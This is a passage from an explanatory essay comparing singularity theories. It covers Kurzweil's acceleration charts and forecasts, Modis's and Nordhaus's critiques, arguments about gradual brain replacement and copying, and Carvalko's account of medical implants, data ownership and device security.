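| 2. Biology | DNA |
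| 3. Brains | Patterns of neural activity |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines combined |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter it reaches to compute as efficiently as physics allows. Kurzweil uses "evolution" for any growth of order. This is much broader than Lewontin's three conditions, which atoms do not meet because they do not reproduce. Biologists also dispute whether evolution has a direction.

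Kurzweil's evidence for a single sequence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life through the first mammals, stone tools, farming and printing to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took. Both scales are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. The points fall close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. To show that the pattern does not depend on his own choice of events, Kurzweil drew a second chart from fifteen lists, whose sources included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

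Many of these data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) explains how he gathered the data and what is wrong with them. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One reached him without dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted on the Internet. Only Sagan's list both came with dates and covered the whole period from the big bang to the twentieth century. Modis sorted the 302 milestones into 28 clusters and treated every cluster as equally important.

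He also had to decide how much change each cluster brought. He defined importance as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the change must be larger whenever the gap is shorter. Milestones that get closer together therefore count as accelerating change by definition.

A more basic problem is that people remember recent events in greater detail. A list with one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago would form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, even if the compiler just knew less about the distant past. A scholar in the year 1500 with the same habit would have found history accelerating towards 1500. Modis raises this possibility himself, after an acquaintance told him that Facebook was as important a milestone as the Internet. Using fifteen lists does not solve the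 problem if all the compilers share the habit.

The chart does offer some evidence of acceleration, since evenly spaced events would have given a flat line, and complex life took far longer to appear than cities did. But it is poor evidence for a date. Modis fitted two curves to the same 28 clusters. An exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one arriving every six days by 2022. An S-curve put the next in 2033 and the one after in 2078. In a later paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis counts the absence of milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 as evidence against a Singularity. Whether a milestone has occurred is again a matter of judgement, and he suggests that advances in AI may turn out to be part of the one he expects around 2033, but milestones have clearly not been arriving every six days. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History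 Implications* fits the milestones to a third kind of curve, a hyperbola. Like Moravec's curve, it becomes infinite at a finite date, which Kurzweil says real growth cannot do.

### Why an S-curve first looks exponential

Modis's second criticism is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply until the grass runs short, and their numbers then level off. The usual formula for such an S-curve is the logistic function

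*X* = *M*/(1 + exp(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *M* is the ceiling, *a* sets the steepness and *t*₀ is the time at which growth is halfway to the ceiling. Well before *t*₀, the formula is almost the same as the exponential *M* exp(*a*(*t* − *t*₀)). The table uses a ceiling of 100, a steepness of 0.1 per year and a midpoint in year 50.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
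| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| 40 | 36.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 60 | 272 | 73 |
| 80 | 2,009 | 95 |

For twenty years, an observer with slightly inaccurate measurements could not tell the exponential from the S-curve. The difference reaches 15 per cent when the S-curve is at 13 per cent of its ceiling, which Modis takes as roughly the point where people notice it. By year 80, the exponential is 21 times as high as the S-curve.

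Kurzweil often refers to the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth becomes dramatic. Modis observes that an exponential has no such point, because the apparent bend moves with the scale of the graph. He argues that if the word means anything, it marks the time when a growing technology begins to seriously affect society. In his examples, including US oil production and world population, this happened at 7 to 13 per cent of the eventual ceiling. He concludes that a technology at its "knee" would have at most a fourteenfold increase still to come, far too little for a Singularity.

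That rule comes from a handful of cases, and Modis's forecasts show how hard it is to predict a ceiling. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent within ten years, with a new phase of growth possible later. About two-thirds of the world's population is now online. His analysis of the US economy is more careful. He found that, by a standard statistical measure, an S-curve fitted the growth data about three times as well as the exponential Kurzweil had described.

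Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that engineers move to a new technology when the old one nears its limit, as they have done at least four times in the history of computing. He expected shrinking transistors to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. If each new technology has a ceiling a hundred times higher than the last, and a new one arrives every twenty years, the S-curves together form an overall exponential curve.

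Modis answers that a series of S-curves can itself level off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and each wave looked like a fresh start, but there were only so many elements to find. Kurzweil agrees that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but he thinks civilisation will not approach that limit this century. The two men therefore disagree about how far away the limit is. Even if physics allows the growth Kurzweil forecasts, engineers may not find the next technology on time.

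### Nordhaus's economic tests

Even if computing keeps advancing at the same pace, other areas of life may not change as quickly. Nordhaus defines an economic Singularity as a sharp rise in economic growth caused by information technology, and examines the conditions required for one. These depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another when relative prices change.

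Suppose that computing becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 14 per cent more computing per worker, and their spending on computing rises by nearly 3 per cent relative to wages. Computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and its rapid progress raises overall growth. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms use only about 5 per cent more computing per worker, and their relative spending on it falls by about 5 per cent. Computing, the fastest-improving part of the economy, then takes up a shrinking share of it, and growth depends more and more on the parts that improve slowly.

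The same reasoning applies to consumers, who need food and housing however cheap software becomes. Nordhaus compared price changes with spending changes across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Spending generally shifted away from the categories whose prices fell fastest, the opposite of what acceleration requires. Even if it had shifted toward them, consumers' choices can raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving sector. Unlimited growth requires substitution in production, with information technology replacing labour.

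Nordhaus simulated that case too. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a version in which the labour force stays constant, capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus derived six predictions from his theory, and the data contradicted four of them. For example, productivity growth should speed up as the Singularity approaches, but it had been slowing down. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he concluded that a Singularity was unlikely before 2100.

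These results count against a specific claim by Kurzweil. In 2001 he took American productivity growth, which reached an annual rate of 5.3 per cent in one quarter of 2000, as a sign that the economy was entering the steep part of its curve. He also argued that official statistics understate growth by at least one percentage point a year because they miss improvements in quality. Correcting for this would raise the growth rate in every year, but it would turn a slowdown into an acceleration only if the understatement had increased over time.

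Nordhaus's tests establish that seventy years of exponential progress in computing did not make the economy grow faster, but they are weaker as a forecast for the rest of the century. They look for an acceleration already under way, and his data come from before the current generation of AI. In his simulation, capital's share rises slowly, so the early signs of an acceleration could be faint.

### The dates 2029 and 2045

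Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. In the test, judges try to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He gave both dates in the 2002 exchange with More, when he had just made a long-term bet on the 2029 prediction, and repeated them in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his recent predictions that by 2029 AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it.

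Kurzweil based his dates on an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach this level by 2010. Nordhaus reports that the fastest machine of 2016 performed 9.3 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that supercomputers had been improving by 82 per cent a year. At that rate, they would have passed Kurzweil's threshold in about 2013, three years later than he predicted, which is a small error for a forecast made nine years ahead.

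The threshold is much less certain, and Nordhaus uses a figure of about 10¹⁸. Kurzweil argues that even large errors matter little when growth is so fast. If the brain were a thousand times more powerful than he thought, his hardware forecast would slip by only nine years. But that estimate assumes double-exponential growth. If computing power instead doubled every two years, the delay would be twenty years.

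Kurzweil stressed that hardware alone does not produce intelligence. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods, and he expected effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Today's leading AI systems instead learned mostly from human writing and from practice on tasks, and nobody has yet worked out how the whole brain works. His date for human-level AI could still prove roughly right, even though he was mostly wrong about how it would happen.

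Most specialists expect to wait longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, about artificial general intelligence. The survey defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

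These figures are comparable to Kurzweil's 2029 prediction, since they concern machines that match people, not a merger with them. His date is about twenty years earlier than the median expert's, and his prediction is more demanding because it includes physical work. However, the experts may be too cautious. In the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, their median forecast was that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

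In 2002 Max More also expected the Singularity later than Kurzweil did, around the middle of the century, again citing the slowness of organisations. Kurzweil answered that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly disturbed his curves.

### Why Kurzweil expects a merger

Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines, so he does not think machines will replace them. He described the process in 2001 and again in *The Singularity Is Near*. It starts with the implants that doctors already use to treat deafness and Parkinson's disease. Later, robots the size of blood cells will travel through the brain's capillaries, communicate with nearby neurons and add artificial connections to the natural ones. He expected such robots by about 2030. The artificial part of each mind will keep improving while the biological part stays as it is.

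Under Kurzweil's assumptions, the artificial share of a person's thinking grows quickly. If the artificial part begins with 1 per cent of the brain's capacity and doubles every year, it overtakes the brain in the seventh year and is about 10,000 times as powerful after twenty. By then the person's thinking is almost entirely artificial, although no machine has displaced a human at any point.

Kurzweil considers the result of merging with machines to be human. In the exchange with More, he asked for the period after the Singularity to be called "post biological" instead of "post human". One of his reasons is that the new intelligence will come from human designs and from the study of human brains. Another is that he defines humanity by its drive to go beyond its limits, so a being that gives up its biology to think faster is still acting as humans do.

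Descent from humans does little to show that future machines would be human, since Moravec's separate robots would also descend from human designs, and he calls them our children, not us. If being human is defined as having a drive to exceed limits, a machine with no human past could also qualify. Kurzweil's dates raise another difficulty. He expects machines to match people in 2029 and the merger to culminate in 2045, so separate machines at least as capable as people would exist for up to sixteen years. His account depends on those machines joining with humans rather than competing with them.

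### Gradual replacement and the copying problem

The stronger case for "still us" is that each person could live through the change without ceasing to exist. Kurzweil imagines surgeons replacing a few of his neurons with artificial ones that do the same job. He feels the same afterwards, and his friends agree that he is. The surgeons continue, region by region, until none of the original brain is left. The argument has three steps:

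1. A person survives the replacement of a few neurons by parts that work in the same way.
2. Someone who has survived one such replacement can survive the next.
3. Therefore, a person can survive the replacement of the whole brain.

Moravec had described a more dramatic version in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon opens the skull of an awake patient, scans the outermost layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the living layer and the program. Once she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue. The process continues layer by layer until the skull is empty and the body dies. The surgeon then connects the computer, now running the whole simulation, to a new body.

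The button is less reassuring than it seems, because an accurate program makes the patient say whatever her old brain would have said. She would report "no difference" even if her experience had changed. Chalmers replies that if her consciousness faded during the operation, she would be completely wrong about her own experience while still reasoning normally, which he finds hard to believe. He regards gradual uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer one part at a time, as a form of survival.

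The three steps also resemble an old puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but removing grain after grain eventually leaves no heap. Defenders of gradual replacement can answer that each grain removed makes the heap smaller, whereas each new neuron does everything the old one did. This is a good answer if a person consists of what the brain does. Someone who thinks a person is a particular living organ will reject the first step if the piece of brain being replaced is large enough.

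Kurzweil himself raises the best-known objection. Suppose that, while he sleeps, a scanner records his brain and builds a working copy. The copy remembers growing up in Queens and insists that it is Ray Kurzweil. But the original wakes up in his bed, and would not agree to die just because the copy will live on. The copy is therefore someone else, however similar. Kurzweil then points out that gradual replacement also ends with an artificial brain and no biological one. If a man who is copied and then killed has died, a man whose brain is slowly replaced may have died too, without anyone noticing.

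One reply is that the two procedures differ in their intermediate steps. In gradual replacement, each new part works together with the rest of the old brain before the next part goes in, and there are never two people. But if the surgeon keeps the removed neurons alive and reassembles them, there are again two candidates, one with the continuous history and the other with the original parts. Thomas Hobbes raised the same problem in the seventeenth century about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one, with the old planks then assembled into a second ship.

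Another reply is that the body already replaces its own material. Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it flows around rocks, which lasts although the water is always new. If he survives the loss of his atoms, he must be the pattern and not the matter. The comparison counts against the view that people are their atoms, but it does not settle the copying case, because the sleeping man and his copy have the same pattern. The philosopher Derek Parfit instead concluded from such cases that strict identity cannot be what matters in survival, because one person cannot be identical to two. He argued that what matters is the continuation of memory and character, which a copy can have.

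The physicist Roger Penrose objects that nobody can copy a brain perfectly, because nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state. Kurzweil replies that people's quantum states change from one minute to the next, so a copy would be good enough if it differed from him no more than he differs from who he was a minute ago.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that artificial neurons can stand in for natural ones. Researchers in San Diego connected electronic neurons to neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network behaved like a fully biological one. The experiment tested only the behaviour of a small circuit, so it cannot show whether a larger replacement would preserve experience. Kurzweil acknowledges that no objective test can detect consciousness. He predicts that people will accept machines' claims to be conscious because the machines will be so convincing, and he describes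 this as a political prediction, not a philosophical argument.

The gradual-replacement argument relies on each new part doing exactly what the old one did. Kurzweil's merger, however, is meant to add abilities that no brain has, until the additions far outweigh everything else. So even if gradual replacement preserves a person, the argument cannot show that someone survives becoming a billion times more intelligent, or that the result is human. A large change need not make someone a different person, since a child grows into a very different adult and remains the same person.

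### Continuity or a break

Kurzweil and Vinge agree that greater-than-human intelligence is coming and that technology will then improve itself. Vinge thought this would break with the past, but Kurzweil sees the Singularity as the nearly vertical part of a curve that began with life, with growth staying finite throughout. Kurzweil also believes that people can say something useful about what comes afterwards, although he found this difficult even after decades of thought.

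Vinge and Kurzweil disagree more deeply about who takes part. Vinge saw enhancing people as only one possible route to superhuman minds, and the others might leave humanity behind. Kurzweil sees enhancement as the normal course of events. In his account, people's ability to understand change improves along with their minds, and someone will always be able to follow what is happening.

Kurzweil concedes that the Singularity will look like a rupture to people who stay unenhanced. He expects superhuman minds to look after them, using a trivial part of their power. In one of the imaginary conversations in his book, a woman from 2004 asks what will happen if she wishes to remain as she is, and an artificial assistant from 2048 promises to be devoted to her anyway. Her safety would depend on the goodwill of minds she could not understand, which is the situation Vinge described.

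## Joseph Carvalko's evolutionary gap: computers inside the body

Joseph Carvalko's theory, like Kurzweil's account of the human-machine merger, begins with medical implants. The phrase "evolutionary gap" comes from the subtitle of his book. Carvalko writes less than Kurzweil about how much implants will increase people's intelligence and more about who will control the implants. As a patent lawyer, he asks who may read an implant's data, who may change its software, and what happens to the patient when the manufacturer stops supporting it.

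He came to these questions from engineering. After serving as a radar technician in the US Air Force, he designed and programmed computers that recognised patterns in images of cells. He has practised law since 1980 and teaches law, science and technology at Quinnipiac University in Connecticut. He is also a cyborg, meaning that he has a machine built into his body, and Danaylov traces *The Techno-Human Shell* to that experience.

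### What the gap is

Readers have to infer what the subtitle means, and Carvalko's short story *Crossing the Evolutionary Gap* is the best guide. Its narrator, Helen Mensa, remembers wanting as a child to fly across the "Southern Gulf" like a monarch butterfly, then realizing that only animals whose form had changed over millennia could make the crossing. Later she agrees with her interviewer that people in a ruined climate had needed to adapt faster than normal evolution allows. The gap therefore seems to be a distance that living things cross by changing their bodies. Natural selection needs thousands of generations to cross it, while a jump uses technology to cross it within a lifetime or two.

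The story can also be read more narrowly, with the gap being how far natural selection lags behind changes in the environment. On that reading, people would need to jump only in an emergency. But in his non-fiction, Carvalko expects medicine, commerce and the wish for a longer life to change people's bodies without any emergency, so the wider reading suits his work better.

Carvalko also argues that putting technology inside the body matters because it gives people less control over it. People have always depended on tools outside the body, but they can put a phone down. An implant keeps acting even when its owner has forgotten it, and removing it takes a surgeon.

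### From pacemakers to a new anatomy

The first stage of Carvalko's mechanism is medical and already under way. A pacemaker is a small computer with sensors, memory, a radio and a means of stimulating the heart. According to *The Implications of Interfacing In-The Body Technologies to the Outer World* (Carvalko, 2013), such devices communicate over a reserved radio band between 401 and 406 megahertz. Their power is limited to 25 millionths of a watt, which carries a signal a couple of metres. A receiver in the room can then pass the data to any computer on the Internet. Carvalko expects the same arrangement to serve artificial organs, stimulators for pain and depression, and processors that improve knowledge and skill. He cites Kurzweil's forecast of implanted health devices by 2020 and non-medical uses a decade or two later.

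In the second stage, the devices would shrink until they could work beside and within cells. Some would be tiny processors, and others would use synthetic DNA, which engineers make to a chosen sequence. They would stay in the body permanently to deliver drugs, destroy germs, regulate metabolism and improve thinking.

Carvalko's figures for this stage are inconsistent. He predicted that processors would go from 40 billion operations per second in 2012 to 330 billion in 2020, doubling about every 2.6 years. He also expected that within two decades a processor the size of a bacterium would reach 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times his estimate for the human brain. But he also wrote this speed as "10 trillion", which is 10¹³, a hundredth of his brain estimate. The smaller number fits his own growth rate better, since processors growing at that rate would reach 10 trillion operations per second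 in 2033 but not 10¹⁶ until about 2059.

Physics is a harder obstacle than the date. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. If each operation erases one bit, 10¹⁶ operations per second need at least 30 millionths of a watt, about ten million times the power an average human cell uses. Even ten trillion operations per second would need about ten thousand times the cell's power. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory escape the limit, but they are still experimental. A processor that only had to release a drug at the right moment could be far slower, so the calculation is evidence against brain-like computers inside cells, but not against the medical uses.

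Carvalko's book covers the best-known dispute about building such devices, between the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley. Drexler proposed machines that would assemble objects molecule by molecule. Smalley objected that the machines' "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to work in such a small space and would stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler answered that enzymes build molecules without fingers. Synthetic DNA fits Drexler's argument, since cells already build the proteins that DNA specifies, but nobody has shown how to get from proteins to a general-purpose processor.

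In Carvalko's third stage, "Darwinian evolutionary rivers" merge with those of the designers, and people stop thinking of the technology as an addition. This could happen if parents had every child fitted with devices, so that nobody remembered a body without them, or if engineers changed the genes that children inherit. Helen's world uses both methods, although she says most children are still born "aboriginal", her word for unaltered.

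The difference matters to whether the jump counts as evolution. Implants are not inherited, so if one generation stopped giving them to its children, the children's bodies would be like ours. Carvalko (2013) suggests a more indirect effect, in which "artificially altered and controlled metabolisms" gradually change the course of natural evolution. Medicine can do this by keeping people alive who would otherwise have died before having children. Pacemakers have very little of this effect, because most recipients are past the age of having children. So unless engineers change inherited genes, Carvalko's third stage depends mainly on each generation continuing the custom of fitting implants.

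### Real and apparent autonomy

Carvalko expects computers inside their bodies to give people more intelligence, better health and longer lives. In return, according to the text that the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, people "relinquish actual autonomy for apparent autonomy". Machinery working below their awareness will make choices that they experience as their own.

As an example, Helen says her early implants damped the impulse to run from danger, which gave the network time to assess a threat and send her processor instructions for responding. Someone with such an implant would feel calm, decide to stay and have good reasons for staying. But the network would have made the decision before she began to think about it.

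The weakest part of Carvalko's argument is that he blames the machines' "deterministic logic." A pacemaker follows fixed rules without its owner's awareness, and it doesn't reduce the owner's freedom. The brain may be deterministic too, and many philosophers think people can act freely even if it is. Helen's case is different because somebody else wrote the rules for their own purposes, and she can neither inspect nor refuse them. Carvalko's fiction supports this explanation, because Helen complains about "corporate programmers" and about the difference between what her processor wants and what she wants.

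Doctors have already faced a mild form of the problem. In 2004 a Dutch team described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes deep in his brain. The stimulator let him move but made him manic, and drugs did not help. Without it he was lucid but bedridden. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, when they judged him competent, and he decided to keep it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He had a real choice because the stimulator could be turned off before he was asked. The later implants Carvalko describes would be permanent and spread through the body's cells, so it might be impossible to turn them off before asking the patient.

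Carvalko extends the argument from individuals to culture. People can now reject memes. He adapts Susan Blackmore's idea of the teme, information that machines copy, and predicts that these "techno-memes" will take over from culture. Olson (2013), in *A Review of The Techno-Human Shell, by Joseph Carvalko*, quotes his forecast that the transition "will pass unnoticed, without as much as a whimper". A person notices a change in her values by comparing them with what she used to care about. If software alters both her values and her interest in the past, she has nothing to compare them with. Helen says that her processors discourage her from thinking about the past because the memories are tender and therefore inefficient.

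Carvalko does not need to claim that nobody could notice the change. Such a claim would be impossible to confirm, and any absence of complaint could count as evidence for it. Families often notice a change in a patient's personality before the patient does, and unaltered people could watch for the same thing on a larger scale. In Carvalko's story, Helen, who grew up without implants, sees what has been lost, while the interviewer takes the new arrangements for progress.

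Carvalko also writes that technological replication "will surpass Universal Darwinism" as the main way evolution proceeds. Universal Darwinism is the view that anything copied with variation can evolve by selection. If machines copy and select information, they are an example of Universal Darwinism and cannot surpass it. Carvalko probably means that machines will replace genes and human culture as the main things being copied.

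### A family divided by incompatible implants

*Crossing the Evolutionary Gap* shows how the mechanism might affect one family. Helen is born around 2020. At thirteen she gets a chip in her hand that she uses to pay for shopping. During the 2030s implants are mostly medical. From the 2060s people install devices such as methane sensors and body temperature controls to survive a collapsing climate. Devices for faster and more logical thought follow in the 2080s. Governments decide who gets the survival equipment by testing each person's "utility". Helen compares this with the older custom of giving rich districts better schools.

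The family divides because the devices do not work together. Progress in implants stalls for a dozen years and then speeds up again, leaving early buyers with equipment from before the stall. One of them is Helen's husband Adam, a programmer. When another company buys his employer, it keeps only programmers whose implants run its system. Adam's ten-year-old processor cannot use the new protocols. A replacement costs $150,000, a device to translate between the systems proves unreliable, and copyright prevents anyone from making a better one. He loses his job and never finds another.

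Their son MacArthur has a newer quantum processor. He takes a secret government job, then moves to a technology that his parents' equipment cannot reach. They find his address, but a firewall blocks every message, and neither the government nor the manufacturer will open it. At about ninety, Helen accepts a synthetic genome and becomes posthuman in five years. Adam does not accept one, and they stop talking. He dies some years later.

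No biological barrier separates these people. When the interviewer asks whether the different configurations amounted to different species, Helen replies "Not exactly". Manufacturers have divided the family by keeping their protocols secret, though Helen says they used encryption only to stop competitors from stealing trade secrets. Carvalko's most original contribution is the idea that humanity could split into groups that cannot understand one another, even if none of them is superintelligent and nobody intends the split.

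The split happens more easily in the story than it probably would in reality. Spoken language is a protocol that everyone shares and no company owns, so two people with incompatible implants could still talk. Carvalko has to make his characters stop using it. Helen's colleagues exchange thoughts directly over their network, and her son is unreachable partly because his work is secret. The climate disaster also contributes a lot to the split by giving people a reason to accept implants they might otherwise refuse, and governments a reason to pay for them.

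### Ownership of data and software

Adam's difficulties are as much legal as technical, and Carvalko had already proposed remedies for some of them. Carvalko (2014) argues for "absolute, patient owned medical data" in *Who Should Own In-the-Body Medical Data in the Age of eHealth*, an article in the magazine Technology and Society. He distinguishes the data a device records, such as individual heartbeats, from the information doctors derive from the data and put in a patient's chart. In the United States, the doctor usually owns the chart. Carvalko does not propose changing that, but he wants patients to own the data for three reasons: other people can use the data for nonmedical purposes, misuse can cause serious harm, and the law does little to protect the data.

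He means physical harm. In one laboratory study, researchers used radio equipment bought online to get into an implanted defibrillator. They read the patient's name and diagnosis, reprogrammed the device, ran down its battery and made it deliver shocks that could have killed someone. In 2011 another researcher showed that hackers could change an insulin pump's dose. Carvalko argues that such an attack is an assault on everyone who has the same model. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that about 465,000 pacemakers needed new software to close a security hole, though it knew of no patients harmed by hackers.

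Others had noticed the same lack of rights. In Brookings' *Our Cyborg Future* (2014), Benjamin Wittes and Jane Chong observe that American law treats a woman with a pacemaker as a person using a machine and gives her no rights in the data it produces. When an airline destroys a quadriplegic veteran's mobility device, he can claim compensation for damaged property and little else, even if he spends months without a replacement.

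For software, Carvalko prefers open-source code, which anyone may read and modify, with regulators supervising the changes. He worries mainly that the company that owns the software in a life-sustaining device decides whether to update it and how much to charge. But he has spent his career obtaining patents for inventors, and he also worries that they will invent less if they cannot profit. As a compromise, which Olson quotes, he proposes that governments reconsider what ownership means for life-sustaining inventions and reform intellectual property law to serve patients as well as companies. In his 2013 slides, he goes further and asks whether anyone should have a private right to certain methods of extending life or increasing intelligence. He fears a society of "haves" with built-in expertise and "have nots" without it.

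Data ownership would help Carvalko's characters more than it first seems, because he counts encryption keys and communication protocols as part of a patient's data. If MacArthur owned his keys, he could open his own firewall, though nobody could force him to. Adam could show his protocols to anyone willing to build him a translator, but he would still need the protocols of his new employer's system, which someone else would own. Requiring manufacturers to make their devices compatible would help him more than owning his data.

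Another weakness of ownership is that owners can sell. A company could ask patients to sign over their data in exchange for a cheaper device, and a sick person is in a poor position to refuse. Lawmakers have mostly granted rights of access instead. Since 2015, American copyright rules have let patients get around the technical locks on data from their own implants. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, entitles users of connected products, including medical devices, to the data they generate. Both give patients part of what Carvalko wanted without making them owners of the data.

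### Conserving humanity

Carvalko's second book on the subject, *Conserving Humanity at the Dawn of Posthuman Technology* (2020), published in November 2019, moves from law to culture. Carvalko argues that genetic engineering and embedded computers have brought people to the edge of an evolutionary change, which he expects to produce extremely intelligent individuals with creative abilities that nobody has now. Much of the book is therefore about what creativity and intelligence are. It ends with two legal questions: who speaks for new forms of life, and who owns what they create.

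The second question extends his argument about pacemaker data. Suppose a composer has an implant that suggests melodies. She and the company that wrote the software might both claim the finished song. If she has had the implant since childhood and cannot tell its suggestions from her own ideas, no one can say which parts are hers. Patent and copyright law both assume a human author, and Carvalko's third stage would make that person hard to identify.

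As a remedy, Carvalko wants people to preserve the stories that brought them to this point and to keep making music, art and literature, so that a creative species does not "simply vanish in the ether" of its own technology. He also asks engineers to take responsibility for the moral effects of what they build. Preserving culture responds to Helen's complaint that her world has cut itself off from everything before it. But the books and songs would survive in Helen's world too, and her contemporaries have no wish to return to them. If implants can alter what people value, as Carvalko believes, an archive will not protect the culture it contains unless the law also limits what the implants may do.

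Carvalko regards the change as certain. In his 2013 slides he called the computerised anatomy "A Matter Of When, Not If". This is in some tension with his appeals for regulation, though the two are compatible if the law can set the terms on which people get implants but not whether they will want them.

### Comparison with Vinge and Kurzweil

| | Vinge | Kurzweil | Carvalko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Minds more intelligent than ours | Technology that speeds up its own development | Medical implants that spread to healthy people |
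| Speed | Perhaps months or days once such minds exist | Exponential, with the Singularity in 2045 | Several generations |
| Superhuman intelligence | Necessary | Necessary, and people share in it | A possible result |
| Control | Humans cannot keep it | Enhanced people keep up with events | Passes to the owners of the devices unless the law intervenes |

Carvalko borrows Kurzweil's implants, his dates and his confidence in faster processors. But in Kurzweil's account the artificial part of the mind belongs to the person and grows with her, while Carvalko's customers depend on a supplier. Kurzweil expects falling prices to spread enhancements to nearly everyone, as they did with mobile phones. That answers the complaint that only the rich will have them, but it does not help Adam, whose problem is a locked standard, because companies can lock cheap devices as easily as expensive ones.

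Vinge's theory is the greater threat to Carvalko's. In *Crossing the Evolutionary Gap*, the change takes about two hundred years, and some people expect the last remnants of *Homo sapiens* to disappear by the twenty-fourth century. If superhuman machines arrive long before then, they might quickly design far better implants, or become the successor themselves while people still had only pacemakers. Carvalko's slow transition requires machine intelligence to stay either limited or under its owners' control. The early part of his theory does not have this problem, because companies can already lock software and abandon old models.

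### A small reception

Carvalko's theory has drawn few replies, unlike the Singularity, which drew them from economists, physicists and philosophers. Olson reviewed *The Techno-Human Shell* for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an organisation sympathetic to human enhancement. She thought its chief strength was that it considered implants from both an engineer's and a lawyer's point of view. She found the book accessible to beginners, liked its imagined scenes of people living with implants, and judged it neither clearly optimistic nor clearly pessimistic. Her review is friendly, and although she calls the evolution of machines the book's central philosophical point, she does not test the claim about techno-memes.

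Ellen McGee, an ethicist who had written about brain chips since the 1990s, wrote nine pages about the book in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in 2014. Carvalko's publications have more than 1,300 citations on Google Scholar, but that total includes his patents and is a poor measure of interest in the evolutionary gap. His theory has received little of the scrutiny that Modis gave Kurzweil's charts, so the lack of published objections doesn't show that the theory would withstand them.

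### Implants in use by 2026

The first stage of Carvalko's mechanism is already happening on a large scale. A worldwide survey counted about a million pacemakers implanted in 2009, roughly a quarter of them replacements. By 2022 surgeons had fitted about a million cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve. Well over 150,000 people have had electrodes placed deep in the brain, mostly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. All these devices treat an illness or replace a lost ability.

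Implants that read the brain are much rarer. These brain-computer interfaces turn signals from neurons into commands, so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or produce speech. Before 2024, fewer than a hundred people had received one, all in research trials. Elon Musk's company Neuralink implanted its first in January 2024. It reported twelve recipients in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026. Other companies in the United States and China are also running trials.

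These trials have recruited people with paralysis or other serious conditions, and the results show why healthy people have little reason to join. In 2023, a woman who had lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease produced 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain. About a quarter of the words were wrong when she could use a large vocabulary. This was a great improvement for her, but healthy people converse at about 160 words a minute without surgery. No interface has yet done so much better than a healthy person's voice and hands that it would count as an enhancement.

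The clearest examples of implants in healthy people are chips under the skin, like the one Helen's grandfather buys her. By 2018, several thousand Swedes, about one in 2,500, had them and used them to open doors or carry train tickets. This was far from the "wholesale use" that Carvalko predicted. Phones and bank cards do the same jobs, and people can replace them without an operation. Helen admits that warning sensors could have gone into clothing. Carvalko's mechanism can get from treatment to enhancement only if an implant offers a benefit that no wearable device can and that is large enough to justify surgery.

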